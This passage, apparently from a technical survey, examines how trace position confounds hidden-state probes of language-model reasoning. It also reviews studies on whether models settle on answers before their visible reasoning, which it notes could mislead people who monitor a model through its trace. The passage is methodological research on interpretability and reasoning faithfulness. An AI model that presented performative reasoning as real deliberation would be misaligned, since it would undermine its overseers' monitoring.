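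Their experiments used images. In chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. After LEACE had erased the tube, a classifier trained to find it did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. The erasure therefore seemed successful, but the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear probe had lost, and the tube remained about as detectable within a diagnosis as it was under LEACE. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for position in reasoning traces.

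### Two timers in one text

Erasure can separate two variables well if the design of the experiment makes them independent. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) built documents of 48 short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright." The language switched between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switched between houses and fields every four. Each document had two timers, the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch. The researchers started the two schedules at random points and analysed three values of each timer. All nine combinations were about equally common, so neither timer predicted the other.

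In ten models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the middle-layer state at the end of each sentence. Before the test, they subtracted each document's average state and a smooth trend in sentence number, which removed most of the absolute position signal.

A timer with three values has three average states, which lie in a plane. Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed this plane from every state, retrained the decoder and measured its accuracy, for which chance is 33.3%. They used separate documents to find the plane, train the decoder and test it.

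| Timer | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing the language timer's own plane eliminated 84% of its above-chance accuracy, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated 1.6%. The topic timer was harder to decode from the start. Removing its own plane eliminated 57% of its above-chance accuracy, and removing the language timer's plane eliminated 2.8%.

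The researchers repeated the test on four models with slower schedules, which produced up to 51 timer values. This time they measured the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and removed enough directions to capture 90% of the variation among the average states, which was about four directions for 51 values. The table shows how much of the correlation each removal eliminated.

| Timer values | Own directions removed | Other timer's directions removed | Random directions removed |
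|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.9% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 6 | 75.3% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| 11 | 79.9% | 2.05% | 0.53% |
| 21 | 79.8% | 2.96% | 0.69% |
| 51 | 84.6% | 4.86% | 0.76% |

The separation weakens as the timers get longer. The loss from removing the other timer's directions grows, but stays below 5%. Correlated labels probably do not explain the increase, because the two timers' labels were almost uncorrelated at every length.

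The timers' directions overlap despite this selectivity. In the ten-model test, the smaller angle between the two planes averaged 54 degrees, versus 80 degrees for unrelated planes. A decoder restricted to the topic plane still detected the language timer 17 percentage points above chance, compared with 11 points for a plane fitted to shuffled labels and 44 for the language timer's own plane. Removing the topic plane does little harm to decoding the language timer because the timer is also decodable from other directions. Overlap between a position direction and a content direction therefore does not by itself show that erasing one will destroy the other.

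The effects of the two timers were also roughly additive. Their interaction accounted for 10.1% of the variation among the nine average states, compared with the 5.2% that sampling noise alone would have produced. But even a small interaction can matter. In the example with contexts A and B, the interaction is also 10% of the variation, and it contains all of the content. The ablation results, rather than the small interaction, show that each timer has its own largely separate signal.

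Zhang and Marin-Llobet then tested whether the models use these signals. Moving a state from one timer value's average towards another's changed the decoded value as intended in 94.2% of cases. But moving the language timer from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect on the model's predictions of a language switch. The models did respond to the schedule, so they had some information about when a switch was due. The models may use other directions, or changing one token at one layer may have too small an effect.

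The separation was less clean in ordinary text. In 3,000 human-written dialogues, one timer tracked a common type of utterance and another tracked emotional remarks. Removing one timer's plane damaged the other timer 12.6% as much as removing that timer's own plane did, compared with about 3.5% in the constructed documents. Separation would probably be harder still in a reasoning trace, because the time since a value was computed is often related to what the model is doing now.

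### What each method assumes

| Method | Balanced data | Additivity | Variation in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting position averages | Needed, unless the averages weight all content classes equally | Position must shift every state at that position by the same vector | Needed to tell position from remaining length |
| Demixed principal component analysis | Needs every combination, and can reweight unequal numbers | Content may interact with time | Traces need a common time axis |
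| Temporal Feature Analysis | Not needed | Old and new information add up, but position has no term of its own | Not needed, but variation will not make it isolate position |
| LEACE | Position and content should be unrelated, or the researcher should erase within content classes | Guarantees nothing against nonlinear probes | Needed to erase position and keep remaining length |

The last column matters because subtracting absolute position does not remove every kind of clock. In the earlier example, token 100 was the last token of one trace and a quarter of the way through another. Subtraction removes the same average from both states, so any difference between them that signals the approaching end remains, and a probe for final answers can still use it. If all the traces instead had the same length, absolute position would determine remaining length exactly, and erasing one would erase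 any linear code for the other.

When trace lengths vary, a researcher can use LEACE to erase both the token index $k$ and the trace length $m$. This also erases any linear code for the remaining length, $m-k$. Relative position, $k/m$, is not a linear function of $k$ and $m$, so the researcher would have to add it as a third variable. Erasing each variable removes at most one direction out of thousands, but that direction may also contain content. For example, models write longer traces on harder problems, so erasing length also erases some information about difficulty.

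Because traces vary in length, the averages at different positions also come from different sets of traces. The average state at token 5,000 comes mostly from hard problems, so subtracting it removes information about difficulty as well as position. One remedy is to estimate every average from the same traces, using only those that reach the last position under study, but the results then apply only to long traces. Another is to estimate the averages separately for easy and hard problems, which requires enough long traces on easy problems to estimate the averages at late positions.

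## Controls that hold position fixed

Suppose that the first and second halves of a set of traces supply equal numbers of states, and that 30% of the early states are positive examples, compared with 10% of the late ones. A predictor that uses only whether a state is early or late then has an AUROC of 0.66. AUROC is calculated by pairing every positive state with every negative one. In 42.2% of the pairs, the positive state is early and the negative one is late, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 10.9%, the positive state is late and the negative one is early, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 46.9%, both states come from the same half, and each tie counts as half a success.

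A probe could reach the same 0.66 with a crude position signal and no information about content. Subtraction and erasure deal with this by altering the hidden states. A researcher can instead leave the states alone and either measure how much of the score could come from position, or set up the comparison so that position can't help.

The most direct way is to compare only states from the same position. If $A_k$ is the AUROC among the states at position $k$, with $n_k^+$ positive and $n_k^-$ negative states, the average over all such pairs is

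$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_k n_k^+n_k^-A_k}{\sum_k n_k^+n_k^-}.$$

The early-or-late predictor has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within each half. A pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on pairs from different positions. If states are spread evenly over 200 positions, only about one pair in 200 shares a position. Averaging within positions requires many traces, with both outcomes occurring at the same positions.

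### Control tasks

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check, the control task. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on altered labels and subtracts its score from the real probe's score to get the real probe's selectivity.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted this idea to position. Their probes predict whether a hidden state, pasted into a run that must answer at once, leads to the right answer. They altered the labels in two ways:

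- The origin control gives every state at a position the same random label. For example, all states at token 57 might be positive and all those at token 58 negative. A probe can predict these labels only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If 20 of the 100 states at token 57 were positive, 20 still are, but they now belong to random questions. A probe can do better than chance only by predicting each position's success rate.

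The table shows average AUROCs over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The last row is more relevant, and it suggests that differences in success rate between positions account for little of the real probe's score. The real probe scored higher than this control in all 50 combinations of task and model, though one of those results means little because Qwen's probe for a causal judgement task scored only 0.52.

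The averages conceal differences between tasks. On Llama's multistep arithmetic, the within-position control scored 0.70, so position could explain a good part of the real probe's 0.88. On Boolean expressions, the control scored 0.51 and the real probe 0.71. The Boolean probe is weaker, but position explains almost none of its score.

The states may contain substantial position information even though the origin control scores only 0.615. If 17% of 200 positions get a positive label at random, the label changes about 56 times between neighbouring positions. A linear probe can't follow that many changes using a signal like the position averages that Song and Zhong measured, which change smoothly and occupy only about a dozen dimensions. The probe could still separate early states from late ones, which is all it would need to exploit the base rates in the opening example.

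The within-position control may also underestimate how well position alone predicts success. It has to learn the success rate at each position from thousands of noisy dimensions, with a weight penalty that the researchers chose for the real probe. A table of these rates, computed from the training questions, would avoid both problems and needs no hidden states.

Shuffling labels between questions also breaks any link between the labels and question difficulty or remaining length, not just their link to the content of a state. If easy questions have more positive states, a probe that detects easy questions will beat the control. A probe that detects remaining length will also beat it if states near the end of a short trace are positive more or less often than states at the same token position in a long one. Shuffling only among questions of similar difficulty, or among traces of similar length,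 would test these explanations.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The average AUROC was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, while the within-position control probes scored only 0.52 and 0.51. This is further evidence against position as the explanation, though a probe that detects easy questions might also transfer between tasks. The origin control isn't useful for this test because its random labels for one task's positions are unrelated to those for another's.

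Selectivity can understate or overstate how much content contributes to the score. Suppose that position alone would give an AUROC of 0.66 and content alone 0.80, and that the two signals are independent and normally distributed. A probe that uses both gets 0.83. Subtracting the position score leaves 0.17, although content alone is 0.30 above chance. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so two signals together add less than the sum of their separate gains. Subtraction therefore tends to understate content, while a control probe that has not fully learned the success rates makes the difference too large. These errors may not cancel, which is a reason to report the within-position average as well.

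### Baselines from position and words

A position-only baseline predicts the label without using hidden states. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* compares such a baseline with one that uses only words. Both predict which of eight operations a span of text performs, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer. GPT-5 labeled the spans by reading the traces, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled spans.

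The position baseline uses the 50 intervals described earlier and marks every interval that a span touches, so it also reflects the span's length relative to the trace. The word baseline is the better of two classifiers that use word counts from the span. The fourth column of the table roughly estimates the score of a predictor that uses both position and words, assuming the two signals are independent and normally distributed.

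| Model | Position only | Words only | Position and words (rough) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.88 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.88 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.86 | 0.899 |

Hidden states clearly beat each baseline, but a probe can use position and words together, so the combined figure is the fairer comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B, hidden states beat it by only about 0.01. The actual combined score would probably be lower than this estimate, because words and position carry overlapping information. For example, phrases that introduce an answer tend to come late. Training the combined baseline would give the actual score and take little compute.

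The word baseline also uses less information than the probe, because it is limited to the words of the span, while the hidden states can include information from all the earlier text through attention. The model computes its hidden states from the text, and GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text, so a good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. The result therefore shows that the hidden states contain more information than word counts. The Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.919 on spans that contained vocabulary typical of a different operation, which is hard to explain if it relied on a few telltale words.

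### Testing within parts of a trace

The same study then grouped spans by the fifth of the trace in which they start and tested its Qwen3-8B probe on each group without retraining it. Researchers call this position-stratified evaluation. The scores come from Qwen3-8B alone, although the study's main text mentions them next to the position baselines for all three models.

| Part of the trace | Operations tested | AUROC |
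|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 7 | 0.973 |
| Second | 5 | 0.930 |
| Third | 5 | 0.947 |
| Fourth | 5 | 0.916 |
| Last | 5 | 0.927 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the overall 0.937. The researchers dropped any operation with fewer than ten examples in a given fifth, and telling five operations apart is a different task from telling eight apart. They also used at most 20 examples of each operation. For one operation with 20 positive and 80 negative examples, the standard error of an AUROC this high is about 0.04, so the differences between the fifths may be noise. (In addition, 14 of the 608 questions appeared in both the training and test data, which is probably too few to matter much.)

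Even so, the probe works well among spans that start at roughly the same relative position, and the position-only baseline couldn't do that for most operations. How much position can still contribute depends on the width of the intervals. Return to the opening example, and suppose that the share of positive states falls steadily from 40% at the start of the trace to zero at the end. The two halves still average 30% and 10%. If the share falls in a straight line from $a$ to $b$ across an interval and averages $p$, ranking states by position alone gives

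$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{12\,p(1-p)}.$$

| States compared | AUROC from exact position |
|---|---|
| Whole trace | 0.71 |
| Within each half | 0.58, 0.69 |
| Within each fifth | 0.53, 0.53, 0.54, 0.56, 0.67 |

The whole-trace figure is higher than 0.66 because exact position is more informative than "early" or "late". Dividing the trace into fifths removes most of the effect of position, except in the last fifth, where positive states are rare and three quarters of them come in the first half of the interval. Final answers could cause the same problem in reverse, since they come at the very end of that interval. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the position-only baseline within each interval.

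### Using a length that nobody knows yet

Relative position depends on the final length of the trace, which the content of a hidden state can affect. Suppose that at token 100 of one trace, the hidden state encodes that an earlier step is wrong, and the model writes 300 more tokens. At token 100 of another, the hidden state encodes no such mistake, and the model writes only 25 more. The two states have relative positions of 0.25 and 0.8. An evaluation that compares states only within the same fifth of a trace therefore never compares these two, even though a probe for detecting mistakes should distinguish them.

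Matching states on absolute position and final length fixes every measure of position at once, but it can also create associations that don't exist in the full data. Suppose half of the problems are hard, and the model makes a mistake on half of the hard problems and half of the easy ones. A trace is long if the problem is hard, if the model makes a mistake, or both. All long traces without a mistake then come from hard problems, but only half of those with a mistake do. A probe that detects only difficulty can therefore predict mistakes among long traces with an AUROC of 0.75.

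A safer control uses only information available at that point in the reasoning, such as absolute position or the countdown that Merzouk and colleagues used. These controls do not remove later information about the remaining length, so the researcher has to decide whether that information counts as content.

### Randomizing the content

If the researcher assigns the content at random, it has no relationship with any measure of position, so the analysis needs no correction. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) used this design to study how a model's position encoding affects how it looks up information in a prompt. Each prompt listed 20 statements such as "the hat is in Box C", with the objects in a new random order every time. The researchers took the hidden state at each box letter and trained one probe to predict the statement's place in the list and another to predict the object.

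Guessing is correct 5% of the time for the place and about 1.2% of the time for the object. The comparison covered three small models with 665 million parameters, which differed in how they handled position. In the second and third models, half of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens.

| Rotary position encoding | Place in the list | Object |
|---|---|---|
| In every layer, with unlimited attention | 94.8% | 99.0% |
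| In every layer, half of them limited to nearby tokens | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Only in the limited layers | 82.7% | 99.4% |

The first model's states identify the place almost perfectly, but this can't explain the object score, because in a random design the place gives no information about which object is there. The third model also shows that the two scores can vary separately, since its place score is 12 points lower than the first model's and its object score is no worse.

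Activation patching suggested that the third model also used position less. Predictions that followed position in the list were 0.30 times as common as those that followed the object or the answer itself in the first model, and 0.14 times as common in the third. However, finding an intermediate result in a long trace is much harder than in the short statements these models read, where the object's name comes only a few tokens before the box letter.

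The model's output determines where content appears in a reasoning trace, but the researcher can randomize the problem, for example by giving it two independent parts and tossing a coin to decide which the model must solve first. Suppose that one part requires a formula and takes 50 tokens, and the other requires checking several cases and takes 200. In either order, tokens 51 to 200 always cover the cases. Only tokens 1 to 50 and 201 to 250 are equally likely to contain either kind of work, so the researcher should use only those tokens or choose parts that take the same number of tokens to solve.

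Randomizing where an event occurs in a trace doesn't randomize how the model responds to it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a trace, then trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow each error. The researchers controlled each error's location and kind, but the label came from the model's response, so it could still depend on location or kind.

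In the first version of that experiment, the researchers labelled the responses partly by searching for words such as "wait", which some of the inserted errors also contained. The kind of error therefore helped to predict the label, and the probes reached 99.9% accuracy. When a language model judged the responses instead, the same type of probe reached 75.0% on the same hidden states. The kind of error was still somewhat associated with the label, so even this figure may be too high.

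### When the control removes the label itself

A control can also go too far. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* reports 100% accuracy in distinguishing deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using Qwen3-14B and 750 problems. Each type of problem came from its own dataset. The researchers probed the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. A probe for the dataset necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical apart from their names.

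The researchers then used regression to remove the effects of dataset, number of answer options and response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Since the dataset determines the type of reasoning, regressing out the dataset also removes the information about type. Every type then has the same average hidden state, and the LEACE proof shows that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deductive reasoning perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the regression may remove real signal, and leaves a more informative regression, which omits the dataset, to future work.

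Its baseline for the number of options is also puzzling. The abductive problems had two options and the others had four, so a classifier using only this number should get two thirds of the problems right, but the paper reports 33.3%. When the researchers kept only the four-option problems, a probe still separated the two remaining types almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the whole explanation. The experiment shows that nobody can tell from these data whether the probes detect reasoning or format, which makes the 100% very hard to interpret.

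Researchers can find out in advance whether a position control would have the same flaw. If $p_k$ is the share of positive states at position $k$ and $\bar p$ is the overall share, the fraction of the label's variation that remains once position is fixed is

$$\frac{\text{average of }p_k(1-p_k)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} .$$

If 30% of states are positive in one half and 10% in the other, 94% of the variation in labels remains within the halves. If the shares are 1% and 99%, only 4% remains, and a probe might perform at chance because it had too few useful examples. The same calculation gives zero for the three datasets.

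### Probes that lose to trace length

A strong baseline can change how we interpret the same probe result. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a failing trace becomes unrecoverable. They divided traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into steps of at least 400 tokens, cut each incorrect trace at many of the step boundaries, and sampled 8 or 16 continuations from each cut. They counted a trace as unrecoverable from the first cut where the continuations' success rate was 10% or lower and stayed there for all later cuts.

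These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The researchers' baseline always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through, with the fraction fitted on other problems. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the true one.

On 2,289 new traces from the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step was correct 46.3% of the time, and the rule was correct 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested a probe that predicts success rates. It was correct 42.9% or 40.5% of the time, depending on its inputs, while the rule was correct 50.3% of the time.

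The probes may still have found something besides length. For the 4B model, the probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the traces, roughly equally in each direction. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups. A more sensitive test would give a single predictor both the trace length and the hidden states, and measure how much the hidden states improve its predictions.

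The experiment also had two weaknesses that could hide a real signal. The true step is uncertain because there were so few continuations per cut. An alignment problem also caused the researchers to read the hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, so in about half of the traces the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. The negative result applies only to these probes and recorded states.

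Comparing steps at similar positions gave a more positive result. Subhnil and colleagues used another probe to estimate, at each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its estimate was lower at the unrecoverable step than elsewhere in the trace. To rule out a decline over time, they repeated the comparison using only steps within 15% of the trace's length on either side. The drop remained for the 8B model but was not detectable for the 4B model, for which they had about a tenth as many traces.

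They also decided beforehand that a probe had to beat the best baseline by 0.05 in AUROC to count as using information from the hidden states. For predicting whether the final answer was correct, the probe scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier using features of the text, such as the frequency of sentences that check earlier work, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than the required margin. Setting a margin in advance prevents researchers from overinterpreting tiny differences, although any particular margin is arbitrary. Another of their classifiers beat the best baseline by 0.055 for the 8B model, which passed, and by 0.049 for the 4B model, which failed.

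### When position is part of the cause

The AUROC of Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model after they removed the effects of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables from its output. Some of this loss is probably appropriate, since a probe that only detects hard problems has not evaluated the reasoning. But a model may also write more because it is failing to solve the problem, and removing the effect of length would then discard part of what the probe was meant to detect.

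The same thing happens in the earlier example, where confidence grows with position. Suppose again that position accounts for 80% of the variance in confidence, and that a probe measures confidence with an error whose variance is a quarter of the total variance in confidence. The correlation between the probe's output and confidence is 0.89 across all positions but only 0.67 at a fixed position, although the probe is just as accurate at every token. The correlation is lower because confidence varies less at a fixed position, while the error stays the same size.

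A lower score at a fixed position doesn't by itself show that the probe was using position. Researchers can check by comparing the probe's typical error, as well as its correlation, with and without position fixed. If the probe measures confidence, its typical error should stay the same when position is fixed. A probe that had learned only the average confidence at each position would have no correlation with the differences in confidence that remain.

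## When a model settles on its answer

Several research groups have concluded that language models settle on an answer long before they write it, and that much of the visible reasoning makes no difference to the result. If so, a person monitoring a model through its trace could mistake a formality for deliberation, and developers could save computation by stopping the model early. The argument has three premises:

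1. Probes can decode the final answer early in the trace, or before it starts.
2. These probes detect the answer itself, and not the difficulty of the question, the stage of the trace or the most common answer.
3. The model uses the decoded information to produce its answer.

Position affects this argument less directly than it affects a probe for checking, because the final answer is the same at every position in a trace. But researchers usually plot decoding accuracy over the trace and interpret a rise as the model settling on its answer, although accuracy can rise for other reasons.

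### Probes before the first token of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a statement contains an anachronism. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and used the difference between the average states for the two answers as a probe. The probe predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks; the main exception was logical deduction.

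| Model | AUROC, anachronisms | AUROC, logical deduction | Deduction accuracy without reasoning | Deduction accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.688 | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.707 | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.690 | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.778 | 78.4% | 88.6% |

This is good evidence for the first two premises. Every state comes from the same point in the prompt, so the stage of the trace can't help the probe, and always guessing the more common answer gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe also predicts the models' mistakes. Gemma 2 9B got 87.8% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning. If both answers were equally common and the mistakes were evenly split, a predictor that always gave the correct answer, using no information about the model, would have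 an AUROC of about 0.88. The probe's AUROC is 0.999, so the state must contain information about this model's own answer.

Cox and colleagues suggest that the models compute their logical deduction answers while reasoning, since reasoning helps most on that task. The differences between models don't fully fit this explanation. Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning and had the best deduction probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. The smaller model's answers may have been too erratic to predict because the researchers sampled them with some randomness.

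Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Therefore I am. I Think* for models that do have special training in reasoning. A linear probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any tokens.

Problem difficulty is a more serious confound when a probe predicts whether the answer will be correct. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this for two models on three sets of mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Before the first token, the probes were 60% to 76.4% accurate. The best result, on olympiad problems with Llama 3.1 8B, barely changed over the trace and was 75.9% at the end. A probe that detects hard problems would produce the same flat curve. A text classifier that saw only the prompt reached 69.1%, so the wording of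 the problem accounted for most of the accuracy above chance. Solutions were also cut off at 512 tokens, so a probe could have gained accuracy by predicting which ones would exceed that limit.

### Comparing hidden states with the written trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice partway through its trace: training a probe on the hidden states, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and asking a second language model to judge from the text so far which answer the first had settled on. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

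On MMLU-Redux, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the reader of the text reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when this happens, though Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the same team, says the word does not imply deception. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the reader's accuracy curves was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

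The reader could reply that the text didn't yet settle the answer, which discouraged it from solving the question itself. The gap therefore shows that no answer has been stated in the trace yet, but it does not show that the hidden states contain more than a good solver could get from the question alone. The forced answers are better evidence of early knowledge because they come from the model itself.

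A forced answer may be only a first guess, but in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realizations and reversals per step as the others. We would expect this if the probe's confidence measured how settled the model was.

The type of probe affects what the result means. Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which looks at all the states so far and learns which to weight most. Averaged over the trace, its accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 88.0%, according to Goodfire. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 31.9%, where chance is 25%. A high score late in a trace does not show that the late states contain the answer, since the attention probe may be using an early state. An answer in an early state still counts as early knowledge, because the model's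 own attention can also look back. The single-token probes may have failed because few tokens carry the answer, or because the direction that carries it changes along the trace.

### Tasks where the answer comes late

Other tasks show no early answer. In Kudo and colleagues' two- and three-step arithmetic problems, probes recovered Qwen 2.5 7B's final answer at most 17% to 22% of the time before the trace began, and 95% to 100% of the time during it. The change was even sharper in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, where a specially trained model counted how often a digit occurs and said whether the total was odd or even. Just after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, the probe scored 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. After the last digit, it scored 0.97.

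A partial count gives the model no basis for committing early on these tasks, because one more digit can always turn odd into even. On knowledge questions, the same study found early signals of the answer, but they predicted the correct answer less well than the model did when it answered directly. In a further test, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning whenever a probe was confident within the first five tokens. This happened on 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the counting problems, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

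*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act or abstain, and probed for the decision at four points in the reasoning. The probes' AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, no better than a classifier that saw only text. At the end it was 0.976. According to the paper, states taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text the model has just written.

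### Three accounts of a rising curve

Suppose that a probe for a yes-or-no answer has an AUROC of 0.66 early in the trace and 0.92 late. At least three accounts fit these scores:

- **Growing belief.** The state represents the answer along one direction throughout, but weakly at first. With the signal and noise of the earlier examples, the class means move from ±0.3 to ±1.
- **A probe fitted to late states.** The signal is equally strong throughout, but its direction turns by 73 degrees. A probe that has learned mostly from late states works badly on early ones.
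- **Nearness to the written answer.** The state represents the answer only when the model has written it or is about to. This is true of a third of the traces at the early point and all of them at the late one.

Under the last account, the accuracy curve can be smooth even if every trace changes abruptly. If the answer first appears at a random point in each of many traces, average accuracy on four-option questions climbs steadily from 25% to 100%.

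The table gives the scores for each account, assuming plenty of training data. The last column uses the late probe only on traces where the model has not written the answer and is not about to.

| Account | Train late, test early | Train early, test early | Train early, test late | Late probe, early states far from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing belief | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Probe fitted to late states | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
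| Nearness to the written answer | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Testing across positions shows when a probe has been fitted to late states, because a new probe trained on early states succeeds on those but fails on late ones. This test can't distinguish growing belief from nearness to the answer, because both give the same scores in the first three columns. To tell them apart, the researcher has to compare traces that differ in how soon the answer appears, at the same position in each.

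The within-position control that Mehrafarin and Konstas used would rule out the typical answer as an explanation, but none of the three accounts, since each involves real differences between traces at the same position.

None of these studies appears to have trained an answer probe early in a trace and tested it late, or the reverse. Kudo and colleagues and *Why2Speak* trained separate probes at each point, so their low early scores can't be explained by using a probe fitted later in the trace. Boppana and colleagues trained on randomly chosen prefixes of each trace, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kudo and colleagues' problems also use fixed templates, which keep every comparison at a single position. But the answer then appears at the same place in every trace, so their probes cannot distinguish computing a value from being about to write it.

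### The answer or the next word?

Han, Kim and Jeon (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026) directly tested how nearness to the stated answer affects decoding. In their main task, a model reasons about several named candidates and picks one. They first aligned Qwen3.5-4B's traces at the point where the conclusion names the answer. Sixteen tokens before that point, a probe for the answer was 18% accurate, which is about chance. Its accuracy was 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

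They then chose tokens that came just before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. At these tokens, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. Both probes use the same positions, so position can't give either an advantage.

| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
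| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The states almost always revealed the next name and hardly ever the final answer. The probe was strong enough to detect an artificial answer signal that Han and colleagues added to the states, recovering it above the observed level even at a tenth of the full dose. A real signal might take another form, though, and the analysis used only correct traces.

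The result reversed when Han and colleagues used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* on Qwen3-8B as it answered four-option MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. At tokens where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the next-option probe. The final-answer probe was already 40 points ahead before the model had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, which again suggests that it detected the model's own choice.

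Nearness to the written answer therefore can't explain all of the early decoding on MMLU. In traces with measurements on both sides of the answer's first mention, accuracy rose from 73% before it to 90% after, so most of the signal was present before the answer was mentioned. The two settings differ in model, task, type of probe and choice of tokens, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes did not train properly. Han and colleagues also could not find an early answer in a smaller reasoning model. A quarter of the way through its traces on similar questions, their probe was 29% accurate, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. But this probe covered only 64 tokens at a time and could have missed an answer represented further back.

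### Signals near the end of the trace

Signals of whether the answer is correct, as opposed to what the answer is, may also be strongest late in a trace. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks and sampled 128 traces per question. They trained a small network to tell correct traces from incorrect ones using only how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were at each token, not the text or hidden states.

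Windows of 64 tokens were generally better for telling right traces from wrong ones when they were nearer the end. Every window has the same length and a known distance from the end, so neither the amount of data nor differences in remaining length can explain the trend. But the final windows may include the written answer, and a model's confidence while copying out a result could differ between right and wrong traces. Measuring each window's distance from the first appearance of the answer would show whether the signal comes before the answer.

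Question difficulty could also help the network, but it probably doesn't explain everything. Liu and colleagues chose each question's answer by a vote across its traces, weighting each trace by its score from longer windows, and this beat an ordinary majority vote. If the scores measured only difficulty, all the traces for a question would have roughly equal weights and the weighting would change little.

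### Does the model use the early answer?

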